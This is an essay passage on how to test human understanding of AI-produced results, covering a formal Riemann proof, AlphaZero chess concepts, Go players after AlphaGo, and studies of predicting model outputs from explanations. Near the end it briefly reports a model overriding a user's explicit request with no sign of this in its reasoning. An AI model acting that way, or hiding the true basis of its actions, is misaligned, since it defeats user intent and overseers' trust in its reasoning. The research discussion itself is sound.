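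### Whether a proof has to be readable

Some people go further and doubt that an unreadable proof serves the purpose of a proof at all. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, meaning that mathematicians can grasp its ideas and pass them on. Their main reason is that a traditional proof gives you grounds for belief that don't depend on trusting anyone's word, because in principle you can check it all yourself.

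Anybody with a large enough computer can check Alpöge's proof, and dozens of people did, but they learned only that Lean accepts it. Heidari and Mohseni would count that as the word of a trusted witness. If you run the program yourself, you no longer depend on Anthropic or the other people who ran it, but you still depend on the people who understand the checker.

Thomas Hales, by contrast, cares that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilisation. He knows how much work reliability takes. After he proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, the formal proof took about 20 work-years. By his standard, the checks of 21 November matter a great deal even if nobody can explain the argument.

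An event on the day of the release supports Hales. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The draft had already had months of attention from another mathematician. Some eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that readers had used AI models to check it and had told him of problems. People could read the draft and share its ideas, but that didn't make it reliable.

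I think most of this dispute is about what mathematicians should want, and a tester doesn't have to settle it. De Toffoli and Duede don't deny that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and Hales doesn't say that running Lean gives anyone insight. De Toffoli and Duede's notion of shareability still suggests a useful test, in which one mathematician explains a component to another, who then has to defend it alone.

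### The four-colour theorem

Nobody could read all of Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem either, but its strategy is simple to explain. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. If it had a region with three neighbours, you could shrink that region away, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the region back in a colour its neighbours don't use. So the smallest map can't contain such a region.

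Every map has at least one region with five neighbours or fewer. In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he could show that the smallest map needing five colours can't contain such a region, but his argument for five neighbours was wrong, and nobody noticed for eleven years. Appel and Haken replaced the single region with a list of almost two thousand arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in every map. They used a computer to show that the smallest map needing five colours can't contain any of them.

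A reader who has followed this argument can answer what-if questions, such as whether it works for maps on the surface of a doughnut. It doesn't, because every region there can have six neighbours, so the step that guarantees a region with five or fewer fails. Some maps on a doughnut need seven colours.

For the four-colour theorem, people knew the outline and where the difficulty lay from the start, and could do the easy cases by hand. They gave the computer a long list of cases, all of the same kind. If you understand how the computer removes one arrangement, you have a fair idea of how it removes the others. The thirteen hypotheses behind (M) are probably less alike. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Kakaes quotes, says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Someone who knows one branch well may have learned very little about the next. The people who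 wrote the four-colour proof had also designed its strategy, whereas readers of the Riemann proof have to recover much of its strategy from the code.

### When no one person knows all of it

It's quite possible that nobody will ever know the whole Riemann proof in detail. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is a precedent. It took about a hundred mathematicians and thousands of pages, and each of them mastered only part of it. Cohn describes human knowledge in general as a patchwork with enormous gaps. For results like these, it may make more sense to test a community's understanding than one person's.

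One way to test whether the community understands the Riemann proof would be to list its components and check, for each one, whether somebody can answer questions about it without an AI system. The community probably starts well, because most of the code builds tools, and specialists already understand the ones that come from established theories. The thirteen hypotheses need the closest attention. If people could answer questions about ten of them, it would be better to name the other three than to report a score of 77%.

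Even if every part of the proof has someone who understands it, someone also has to know how the parts connect. Thirteen specialists, each with one hypothesis, could answer every question about their own part without any of them knowing why the thirteen together imply (M). A tester could ask what one component needs from another, and whether a weaker version would do. It also matters how many people know each part, because if only one person can explain a component, the community loses that understanding when that person retires.

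A complete formal proof can make this kind of knowledge less likely to develop. Tao imagines an AI system turning the whole classification of finite simple groups into a million lines of tangled code. Everyone would then be certain of the theorem, but far fewer people would volunteer to write a clear version, because credit in mathematics goes to whoever is first. This hasn't happened with the Riemann hypothesis, which is so famous that a 265-page guide to the proof appeared within two days and a lecture on it filled a theatre within two weeks. Most of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October will not have someone like Rubinstein to explain them.

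## Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Nobody can yet mark most questions about why the Riemann proof works. Chess is easier to test, because a program that plays better than any human can mark the answers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four of the world's best players could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It tested transfer, using positions the players hadn't seen.

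### An idea as a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves for a given position, with a search through possible continuations. The network converts each position into a series of lists of numbers called activations. Each list has 16,384 numbers in the layers that the researchers studied.

Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the space of these lists. A direction is another list of 16,384 numbers, v, which gives each activation a weight. Multiplying each activation in a list z by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present. There was some reason to expect this to work, because McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts correspond closely to AlphaZero's activations, although nobody had programmed them in.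 The method will miss any concept that the network doesn't store as a direction.

When people already know a concept, they can find its direction by labelling positions that contain it. To find unknown concepts, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They looked for weights that score the chosen line at least as high at every move t:

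v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ₜ from a rejected one. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, with (2, 5, 1) for the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) for the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 3, so they satisfy the inequality, but so do many others, such as (0, 3, 1), which give 16 and 13. The researchers therefore took the weights with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

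The researchers searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. This favoured ideas AlphaZero learned late in training.

The method produces a list of weights with no name or description. The researchers roughly describe one concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that any such label oversimplifies.

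### Teaching a weaker network first

Many of these directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice before showing anything to a grandmaster. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept each direction represented. The researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

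The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers collected activations from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In one layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept using a limited number of directions from one set of games or the other. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of a thousand initial candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

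Passing the second filter is limited evidence that a concept is new. Grandmasters may know an idea but leave it out of their games because it is too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues accept that a concept that passes may be closely related to familiar ones and differ only in where AlphaZero applies it.

### Four world champions

All four players had held a world championship title. They first solved a set of puzzles, then had a lesson in which they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept before the lesson and about four after it. The researchers decided at random which puzzles came first and which came last, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. According to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut,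 Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, the players worked at home and had two hours for the first set, one hour for the lesson and two hours for the last set. For a set of twelve puzzles, two hours allows about ten minutes each.

| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
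| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published paper gives player 4's gain as 6%, but going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a rise of 9 percentage points. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one described a set of positions as "very complicated". Schut and colleagues took the comments as evidence that the players understood and appreciated the plans. But praise for a solution the players had just seen shows only that they felt they understood it. One comment is better evidence because it gives reasons for a move, although the player could draw on AlphaZero's continuation in giving them. The player explained that a quiet queen move stops a Black knight from reaching a good square, protects a pawn and prepares a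 pawn advance on the other side of the board, which the player called "not natural".

### How far luck can move a score

A player who has a one in three chance of solving any puzzle of this kind, and who learns nothing between two sets of twelve, would average four correct on each set. But the player would still score higher on the second set about 41% of the time, by at least two puzzles 26% of the time and by at least three 14% of the time. So the gains of players 2 and 3 are, on their own, very weak evidence of learning.

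Player 1's result is harder to attribute to luck. If five solved puzzles were scattered at random among 24, all five would fall in the last 12 about 2% of the time. But there were four players, so the chance that at least one of them would show a pattern like this is higher.

The combined result is stronger. If every puzzle were an independent try, luck would produce a gap as wide as that between 13 of 52 and 24 of 51 only two or three times in a hundred. The paper makes the evidence look better than that by reporting an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (the typical size of the error in an average) of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because with eight rises, three ties and two falls, all in whole puzzles, it can't be much below 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, instead of seven.

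A tester would need about 70 puzzles before the lesson and 70 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 47% in a single player. At ten minutes each, the puzzles would take a world champion more than 23 hours.

The researchers didn't pick these players for doing badly at first, so regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually low scores to be followed by higher ones, shouldn't have raised the average. It matters more for the concept they single out as learnable, on which a player went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. Someone with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle will solve none of the first four and at least two of the next four about 8% of the time. Among 13 concepts, you would expect about one such result without any learning.

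### The missing comparison

The study's main problem is that it had no control group. Even if the rise wasn't due to luck, something other than the concepts could have caused it. By the last set, the players had more practice with this kind of puzzle and had just seen a dozen or more examples in which AlphaZero often rejected the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, but reply that top players routinely look for hidden ideas anyway. That is probably true, but players who have just missed three-quarters of the puzzles have a good reason to look harder than usual.

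The researchers did run the right comparison on their student network. They trained some copies on positions that illustrate a concept and others on random positions from AlphaZero's games, then tested every copy on both kinds of position. The copies trained on a concept did better on both kinds, so examples of a concept seem to teach some chess beyond the concept itself. The grandmasters' lesson could also have taught them some chess beyond the concepts it covered.

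A similar comparison with people wouldn't need more grandmasters. Each player had different concepts, so the final set of puzzles could have included some from another player's concepts, with a few of the same kind in the first set as a baseline. If player 1 had improved just as much on player 2's concepts, the lesson would have taught something general, such as distrust of natural moves. If player 1 had improved only on the concepts in the lesson, priming would be a poor explanation.

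### AlphaZero's move as the right answer

The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is fair in positions where only one plan keeps the advantage but unfair in others. The appendix to the 2023 version includes a puzzle with many playable moves, and a drawn position in which a player thought AlphaZero's key move was wrong in practice. The player may have been right, since a human opponent gets tired and makes mistakes. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero tries to play the best move, while people also play against their opponent's weaknesses.

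A fairer score would depend on how much the player's move lowers the chance of winning compared with AlphaZero's. If AlphaZero's move gives a 60% chance and the player's gives 59%, the study still counts the player's answer as wrong. Scoring by the size of the difference would also be more precise, because it uses more information from each puzzle.

Players can also find the right move for the wrong reason. The 2023 appendix shows that the researchers marked one such answer wrong, so the scoring depended at least partly on the written reasoning. But this again requires a human judge to decide whether a grandmaster's reason matches the idea behind AlphaZero's move. The researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples of one concept have in common.

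### Changing the position

A player could do well in the last set by recognising a type of position and the kind of move that goes with it, without knowing why the move works. Recognising patterns is part of what people mean by understanding chess, but a what-if question can show whether the player also knows what the pattern depends on.

One of the study's puzzles suggests how to write a test of understanding. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. Both plans lead to the same position, except that AlphaZero's leaves Black's pawn on h6 instead of h7. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White is better after this trade if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king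 is exposed, but is losing if the pawn is still on h7.

A tester could put the pawn back on h7 and ask whether White should still sacrifice the queen. Someone who understands the purpose of the bishop's detour will say no and can explain that the sacrifice depends on the weakness on h6, while someone who has only learned that AlphaZero often sacrifices the queen in such positions will say yes.

A whole test could consist of such pairs of positions, where a small change makes AlphaZero's idea fail in the second. Players would get credit only if they answered both correctly. This would also deal with much of the priming problem, because a player who had only become fonder of strange moves would get the changed positions wrong.

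Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that, during the lesson, players could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, to find out why it had rejected their plans. The lesson could also include written explanations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes models that can now explain their moves in English. An experiment could give half the players AlphaZero's continuations and the other half the same continuations with an explanation, then test both groups on pairs of positions. The explanations might improve the players' comments more than their answers.

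### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

Evidence from Go covers far more people. The game has two players, who take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and professionals have studied with such programs ever since. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that they train daily with one called KataGo and copy its suggestions, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as the AI more than 37% of the time. A matching move doesn't show whether the player remembered it or worked it out.

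Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tried to separate the two. They used KataGo to score 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 by how much each lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the move scored 97 out of 100. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

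Players seem to have done more than memorise the program's moves. The roughly 60% of their moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have left every previously recorded sequence by move 21. Professionals also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line. By contrast, a reader's comment on the blog post *how go players disempower themselves to ai* describes some chess players who memorise long computer lines and flounder as soon as the game leaves them.

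These results make it very unlikely that the players only memorised whole sequences, but they don't rule out a more flexible kind of memory. A board can be new as a whole while one corner follows a sequence the player has studied many times, and a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second. Players who had memorised many local patterns could pass all three tests.

Such patterns should help less later in the game. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found clear improvement in the first 50 moves of a game but none visible in moves 51 to 140. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) also found the largest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement with the AI's suggestions. So professionals' judgement seems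 to have improved somewhat beyond the openings they could have memorised, but not much in the middle of the game, where their moves fall furthest short of the program's.

The Korean study also had a comparison group, which the chess study lacked. South Korean men must do military service, and players who were serving when the programs appeared had little chance to study with them. Those players did not improve. After strong programs became freely available in October 2017, the other players' average loss per move fell by about 0.28 percentage points relative to theirs. Military service itself probably does not explain the difference, because it had no detectable effect in 2015, before AlphaGo.

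Professionals had improved very little in the year and a half when they could see only AlphaGo's moves. The free programs also showed which other moves the AI had considered, how it rated them and how it would answer any move a player tried. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn more from an AI's reasoning than from its actions alone. This is plausible, and it supports letting grandmasters question AlphaZero. But players could also use the programs to look up the recommended move in any position, which would help someone who only wanted to memorise. The programs also provided unlimited practice, and *Training with AI* (2023) found that early chess computers had improved people's play by standing in for scarce human training partners.

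Work from October 2026 suggests that the middle game did change. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension, or how far the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. Professionals after 2016 kept this tension higher than their predecessors. But the rise began around 2008, when much weaker programs were appearing, so AlphaGo can't have started it.

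High tension by itself is also poor evidence of understanding, since random moves produce more of it than professionals' moves do. Cerioli and colleagues therefore looked at mistakes too. In balanced games, professionals' error rates climb steadily through the late middlegame, while those of strong programs seem to stay low. The professionals have learned to enter more complicated positions but still find them hard to play.

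## Experiments in which people predict what a model will do

A Go professional who chooses KataGo's move has nearly always chosen a good one. With a model that makes more mistakes, predicting its answer and knowing the right answer are different skills. Researchers who study explanations of AI have measured how well people predict models, and many treat accurate prediction as evidence that a person understands the model. That person may still not understand the model's result, and in several of the experiments some people clearly had one kind of understanding without the other.

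### Two tasks and a score

For a model that rates film reviews, forward prediction might mean saying whether it will call a new review positive. In a counterfactual prediction task, people see an input together with the model's output for it, and then predict the output for an altered version of the input. Researchers usually want to know whether an explanation of the model helps, so they compare two accuracies:

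gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a model sorts photographs of leaves into two plant families and is right 80% of the time. A botanist who knows nothing about the model can simply name the true family each time, and will match the model on 80% of the leaves. To block this shortcut, the tester picks 32 leaves, 16 that the model gets right and 16 that it gets wrong. The botanist now matches the model on only 16, no better than tossing a coin. She then studies an explanation that says the model relies heavily on jagged edges, and this time she predicts 24 outputs correctly:

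gain = 24/32 − 16/32 = 75% − 50% = 25 percentage points

If 14 of her 24 correct predictions were for leaves the model got right and 10 were for leaves it got wrong, compared with 16 and 0 before the explanation, then her whole improvement came from predicting the model's mistakes. She has learned about the model without learning any botany. Practice could also have helped her. If a comparison group repeats the test without an explanation and improves from 50% to 56%, only about 19 percentage points of her 25-point improvement are due to the explanation.

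In counterfactual tasks, small changes to the input often don't change the output, so a person can do well without understanding the model by always predicting the same output as before. A tester can prevent this by choosing changes so that half of them alter the output.

### Film reviews and incomes

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's outputs. The 32 undergraduates predicted whether a neural network would call a film review positive, or whether it would put a person's income above $50,000. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted the outputs for new cases. Then they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. They saw no explanations for the new cases, because many kinds of explanation reveal the output.

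Before seeing explanations, people correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. One method, LIME, lists the features that pushed the model towards an output and gives each a weight. It raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 9. The other nine combinations of method and data showed no clear gain. One success in ten is weak evidence, because ten independent comparisons of useless explanations would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the same answers by task, a method that points to a similar example stored by the model improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, and nothing else clearly helped. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

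People can learn what was enough to produce a model's output and still be unable to predict how the model would respond if the input were changed. In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method explained this by pointing to the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary" and made two other changes. The explanation didn't show what the model would do without "bittersweet", and after seeing explanations of various kinds, people got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

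### Predicting a price without noticing that it is wrong

People can do a model's calculation by hand when the model is simple enough. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to run simple models by hand and to answer what-if questions about them. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it calculates its predictions. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either its formula or only its outputs. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation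 differed.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's prices. They didn't follow the model any more closely than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-fact model, although everyone would have done better, on average, by following it. People who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst at predicting the model's prices, probably because they had too much to read.

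The model's formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. The researchers invented a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. This was far too much. People who had seen the formula corrected the price less than people who hadn't, and the second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. The difference almost disappeared in the fourth experiment when a note pointed out the apartment's odd layout, so the formula had probably drawn people's attention away from the apartment. A person can predict the model's price here by arithmetic alone, without thinking enough about apartments to see that the price is far too high.

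### Working out the rule from examples

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could work out a model's rule for themselves. In each of three rounds, the 1,150 participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Some participants also saw heat maps marking the parts of each image that had influenced the model most. The maps appeared only during study, so they couldn't give away the test answers.

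One model had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People without maps correctly predicted 62% of its outputs on average, and people with the best kind of map predicted 82%. Someone who worked out this rule understood the model rather well but learned nothing new about wolves.

Another model sorted similarly shaped leaves into two plant families, using less obvious features such as the veins. The best maps raised people's accuracy in predicting the model's answers from 75% to 85%. This task comes closer to learning from an AI result, because the model separated real plants by features that an untrained person would probably miss. But Colin and colleagues compared people's answers only with the model's outputs. They could have tested whether people had learned any botany by also asking for each leaf's true family.

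No map helped in the last task, which used two kinds of fox that the model often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the important part of an image is but not what matters about it. A bright patch over a fox's ear could mean that the model uses either the ear's pointed tip or its width.

A control group saw maps unrelated to the model, to check whether any extra material would make people concentrate harder. They did about as well as people who saw no maps. Colin and colleagues report their results as ratios, such as 1.34 for the best maps of huskies and wolves, while this section gives percentages. A ratio doesn't show the size of a gain in percentage points, since a rise from 30% to 40% and one from 60% to 80% both give 1.33.

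### Explanations that the model writes

When a language model explains an answer, readers can use the explanation to predict how it will answer related questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, and explained that most Moroccans are Muslim and that people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said it is not hard to find there.

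Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of related questions on which the model's answer matched what people inferred from its explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80% on yes-or-no questions. When the researchers had the models generate explanations for answers they hadn't given, precision fell to 38%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. Precision leaves out questions that the explanation doesn't settle, so used alone it would favour very narrow explanations. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured generality, or how varied the settled questions are.

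Nobody made predictions without an explanation, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a well-informed person who ignored the explanations and answered the related questions correctly might have matched the models nearly as often.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, and found a correlation of only about 0.01 between plausibility and precision. Noisy ratings can't account for this, since different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.39. So an explanation that people find plausible is no more likely to help them predict the model than one they find implausible.

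### Which earlier sentence mattered

Reasoning models write out a series of steps before they answer, and the text often reads like a person thinking aloud. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps influenced later ones. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time, kept everything else, and had the model write the next step again. If the new step differed in meaning from the original, the deleted sentence had influenced the original step.

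The texts came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, working on school arithmetic. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The model's text reaches the step "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the reader must choose which of four earlier sentences the model needed to write it. One option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model's next step would have begun "So first, maybe I should find". Readers were given this alternative beginning as a hint.

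Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions each. They averaged 29%, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking more time didn't help, and neither did a background in science or experience with AI. The most popular option was right on only 40% of the questions. People scored 38% on DeepSeek's texts and 21% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below the guessing level, which suggests that people consistently used a rule that led them to the wrong sentences, perhaps choosing whichever sentence contained the relevant facts.

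That way of reading fails in the sprint problem, though it would be sensible for a human argument. The question already contains the 60 metres, so the model still has the number after the restatement is deleted. Similarly, whenever two sentences carry the same information, deleting just one changes nothing, so the test counts neither as an influence, although the model may need one of them.

The study is good evidence that people can't tell, just by reading, which sentence shaped the next one. It is weaker evidence about whether they misunderstand how the model reached its answer, because a different next sentence can still lead to the same total. The participants could easily have understood the result itself, such as that James runs 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres a week. Levy and colleagues chose easy problems so that the mathematics wouldn't be an obstacle.

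### Steps that change the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure that concerns the final answer. They stop the text just before a step and have the model finish it many times, then do the same just after the step. The step's importance is the difference between two probabilities:

importance = chance of the same final answer after the step − chance before it

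In the opening example, a model working on a geometry problem stops twice to look for an error, introducing the two checks with similar-looking sentences. The first check, of the problem's set-up, does not change the probability of the model's final answer. The second, of one point's coordinates, finds a wrong sign and raises that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues asked AI judges, not people, to pick out the important steps from the text. The better judges beat a simple baseline but scored well below the limit set by measurement noise. A model trained for the task came close to that limit on texts that ended in a wrong answer but did poorly on texts that ended in a right one, which are the texts a person would read to learn from a correct result.

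A reader who knows some geometry might do better on the second check, because a wrong sign matters to both the mathematics and the model. Other parts of a text can matter to only one of them. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that reasoning models often settle on an answer well before the text ends, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at that point cut the text by up to 55% with almost no loss in performance. But a student can still learn from a later step that soundly checks the answer, even though it didn't change the answer's probability.

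A model's written reasoning can also be wrong when its answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used problems for which a program can check every written step. On the hardest ones, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Models trained on reasoning that belonged to other problems never wrote valid reasoning, yet still solved 82% of problems like those in their training. The models may still have reasoned usefully internally, but a person who memorised the text beside a correct answer could reproduce it perfectly in a test and have learned a bad argument.

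### More confidence than accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of how much a model's explanations help people predict its answers. Hong and Roth showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. Accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them. Each round had 700 predictions, so chance alone would typically move the difference by two or three points, even if all the predictions were independent. With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

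The kind of alteration mattered much more than the explanation:

| Alteration | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Adding background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replacing a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Reversing an assumption in the question | 36% | 40% |

When a question changed only slightly, many people did well by predicting that GPT-4 would repeat its earlier answer. When the change reversed an assumption, they did worse than a coin toss, with or without help. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and made predictions worse when they included a vivid detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers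 to be in danger. That prediction was wrong, although the participant had guessed correctly before reading the explanation.

These explanations seem to help AI models more than they help people. In the same study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 30 points and a stronger one by about 15. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, since the AI judges seem to have been able to decline to guess. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also used an AI predictor, and found that explanations contained useful information about the behaviour of every model it evaluated. Both results are compatible with Hong and Roth's small gain for people, because a text can contain information that readers fail to use. The AI judges agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so a tester can't use them in place of people.

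The text can leave out information a person needs to predict what a model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a case in which information the model had overrode the user's explicit request, and its reasoning gave no sign of this. Even a careful reader could not have predicted what the model did.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied persuasion more directly. High-school graduates, 25 in each group, judged whether an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were right. Half of the answers were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

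| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support this only weakly. The reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2. With fewer than a hundred judgements of wrong answers in each group, the 2-point rise could easily be due to chance. People who saw the reasoning text judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw both arguments. The jump in confidence that Hong and Roth found is better evidence that explanations can convince people without informing them.

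### Agents that run for hours

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on whether people can predict what an AI agent will do during a long task. The evidence so far is mostly interviews. *Atlas* (2026) reports on 12 researchers whose agents ran for between less than half an hour and more than 19 hours. They found that the agents' written plans did not fully specify the choices the agents later made. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning texts overwhelming, lost track of the reasoning when the model corrected itself, and searched the web to check individual steps.

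A tester could pause an agent at a decision, show people three or four possible next actions, and ask which one the agent will take. The same agent may act differently each time it runs. If it chooses one action in 70% of repeated runs, even a perfect predictor will be right only 70% of the time. The tester would have to repeat each decision many times to estimate this limit, then compare people's scores with it instead of with 100%.

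### When prediction is evidence about the result

Tao can explain the Jacobian counterexample even if he can't predict what Claude Fable 5 will write next. Once somebody has written down a proof or a formula, people can understand it without understanding the model, so a test of that understanding should ask about the proof or formula and leave questions about which sentence influenced the model to a different test.

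Sometimes the model itself is the only result to test people on. For example, if a model predicts which compounds dissolve in water and nobody has managed to state its rule, the finding is the pattern of its outputs. A chemist who can predict those outputs for new compounds probably understands part of the pattern, provided that the model is right about those compounds and the chemist is using chemistry rather than a habit such as always guessing that a compound will dissolve.

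A tester could check this by asking, for each compound, what the model will output and whether the compound will really dissolve. Suppose the model is right about 10 of 20 compounds. Someone who knows only the chemistry will be right about whether all 20 dissolve but, by assuming the model gives the same answers, will predict only 10 of its outputs. Someone who knows only the model will get the reverse scores. A person who gets nearly all 40 answers right knows the chemistry and also where the model departs from it, which amounts to fault detection. Using pairs of compounds that differ in a single group of atoms, like the pairs of chess positions, would make it harder to succeed by relying on superficial features.

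Predicting a model is also useful to people who have to rely on answers they can't check. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people use one answer to judge what else a model can do. It found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them, because the models fail where people don't expect them to. Someone who could predict those failures could tell which results to accept, even without knowing why any of them hold.

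## Programmers tested without the AI they had worked with

Programmers now often finish a job with working code that an AI system wrote. A tester can find out what they learned from the job by taking the AI away and asking them questions. This stops them from passing by copying the AI's answers, but the tester has to decide what they should be able to do without the AI.

### What there is to understand in a program

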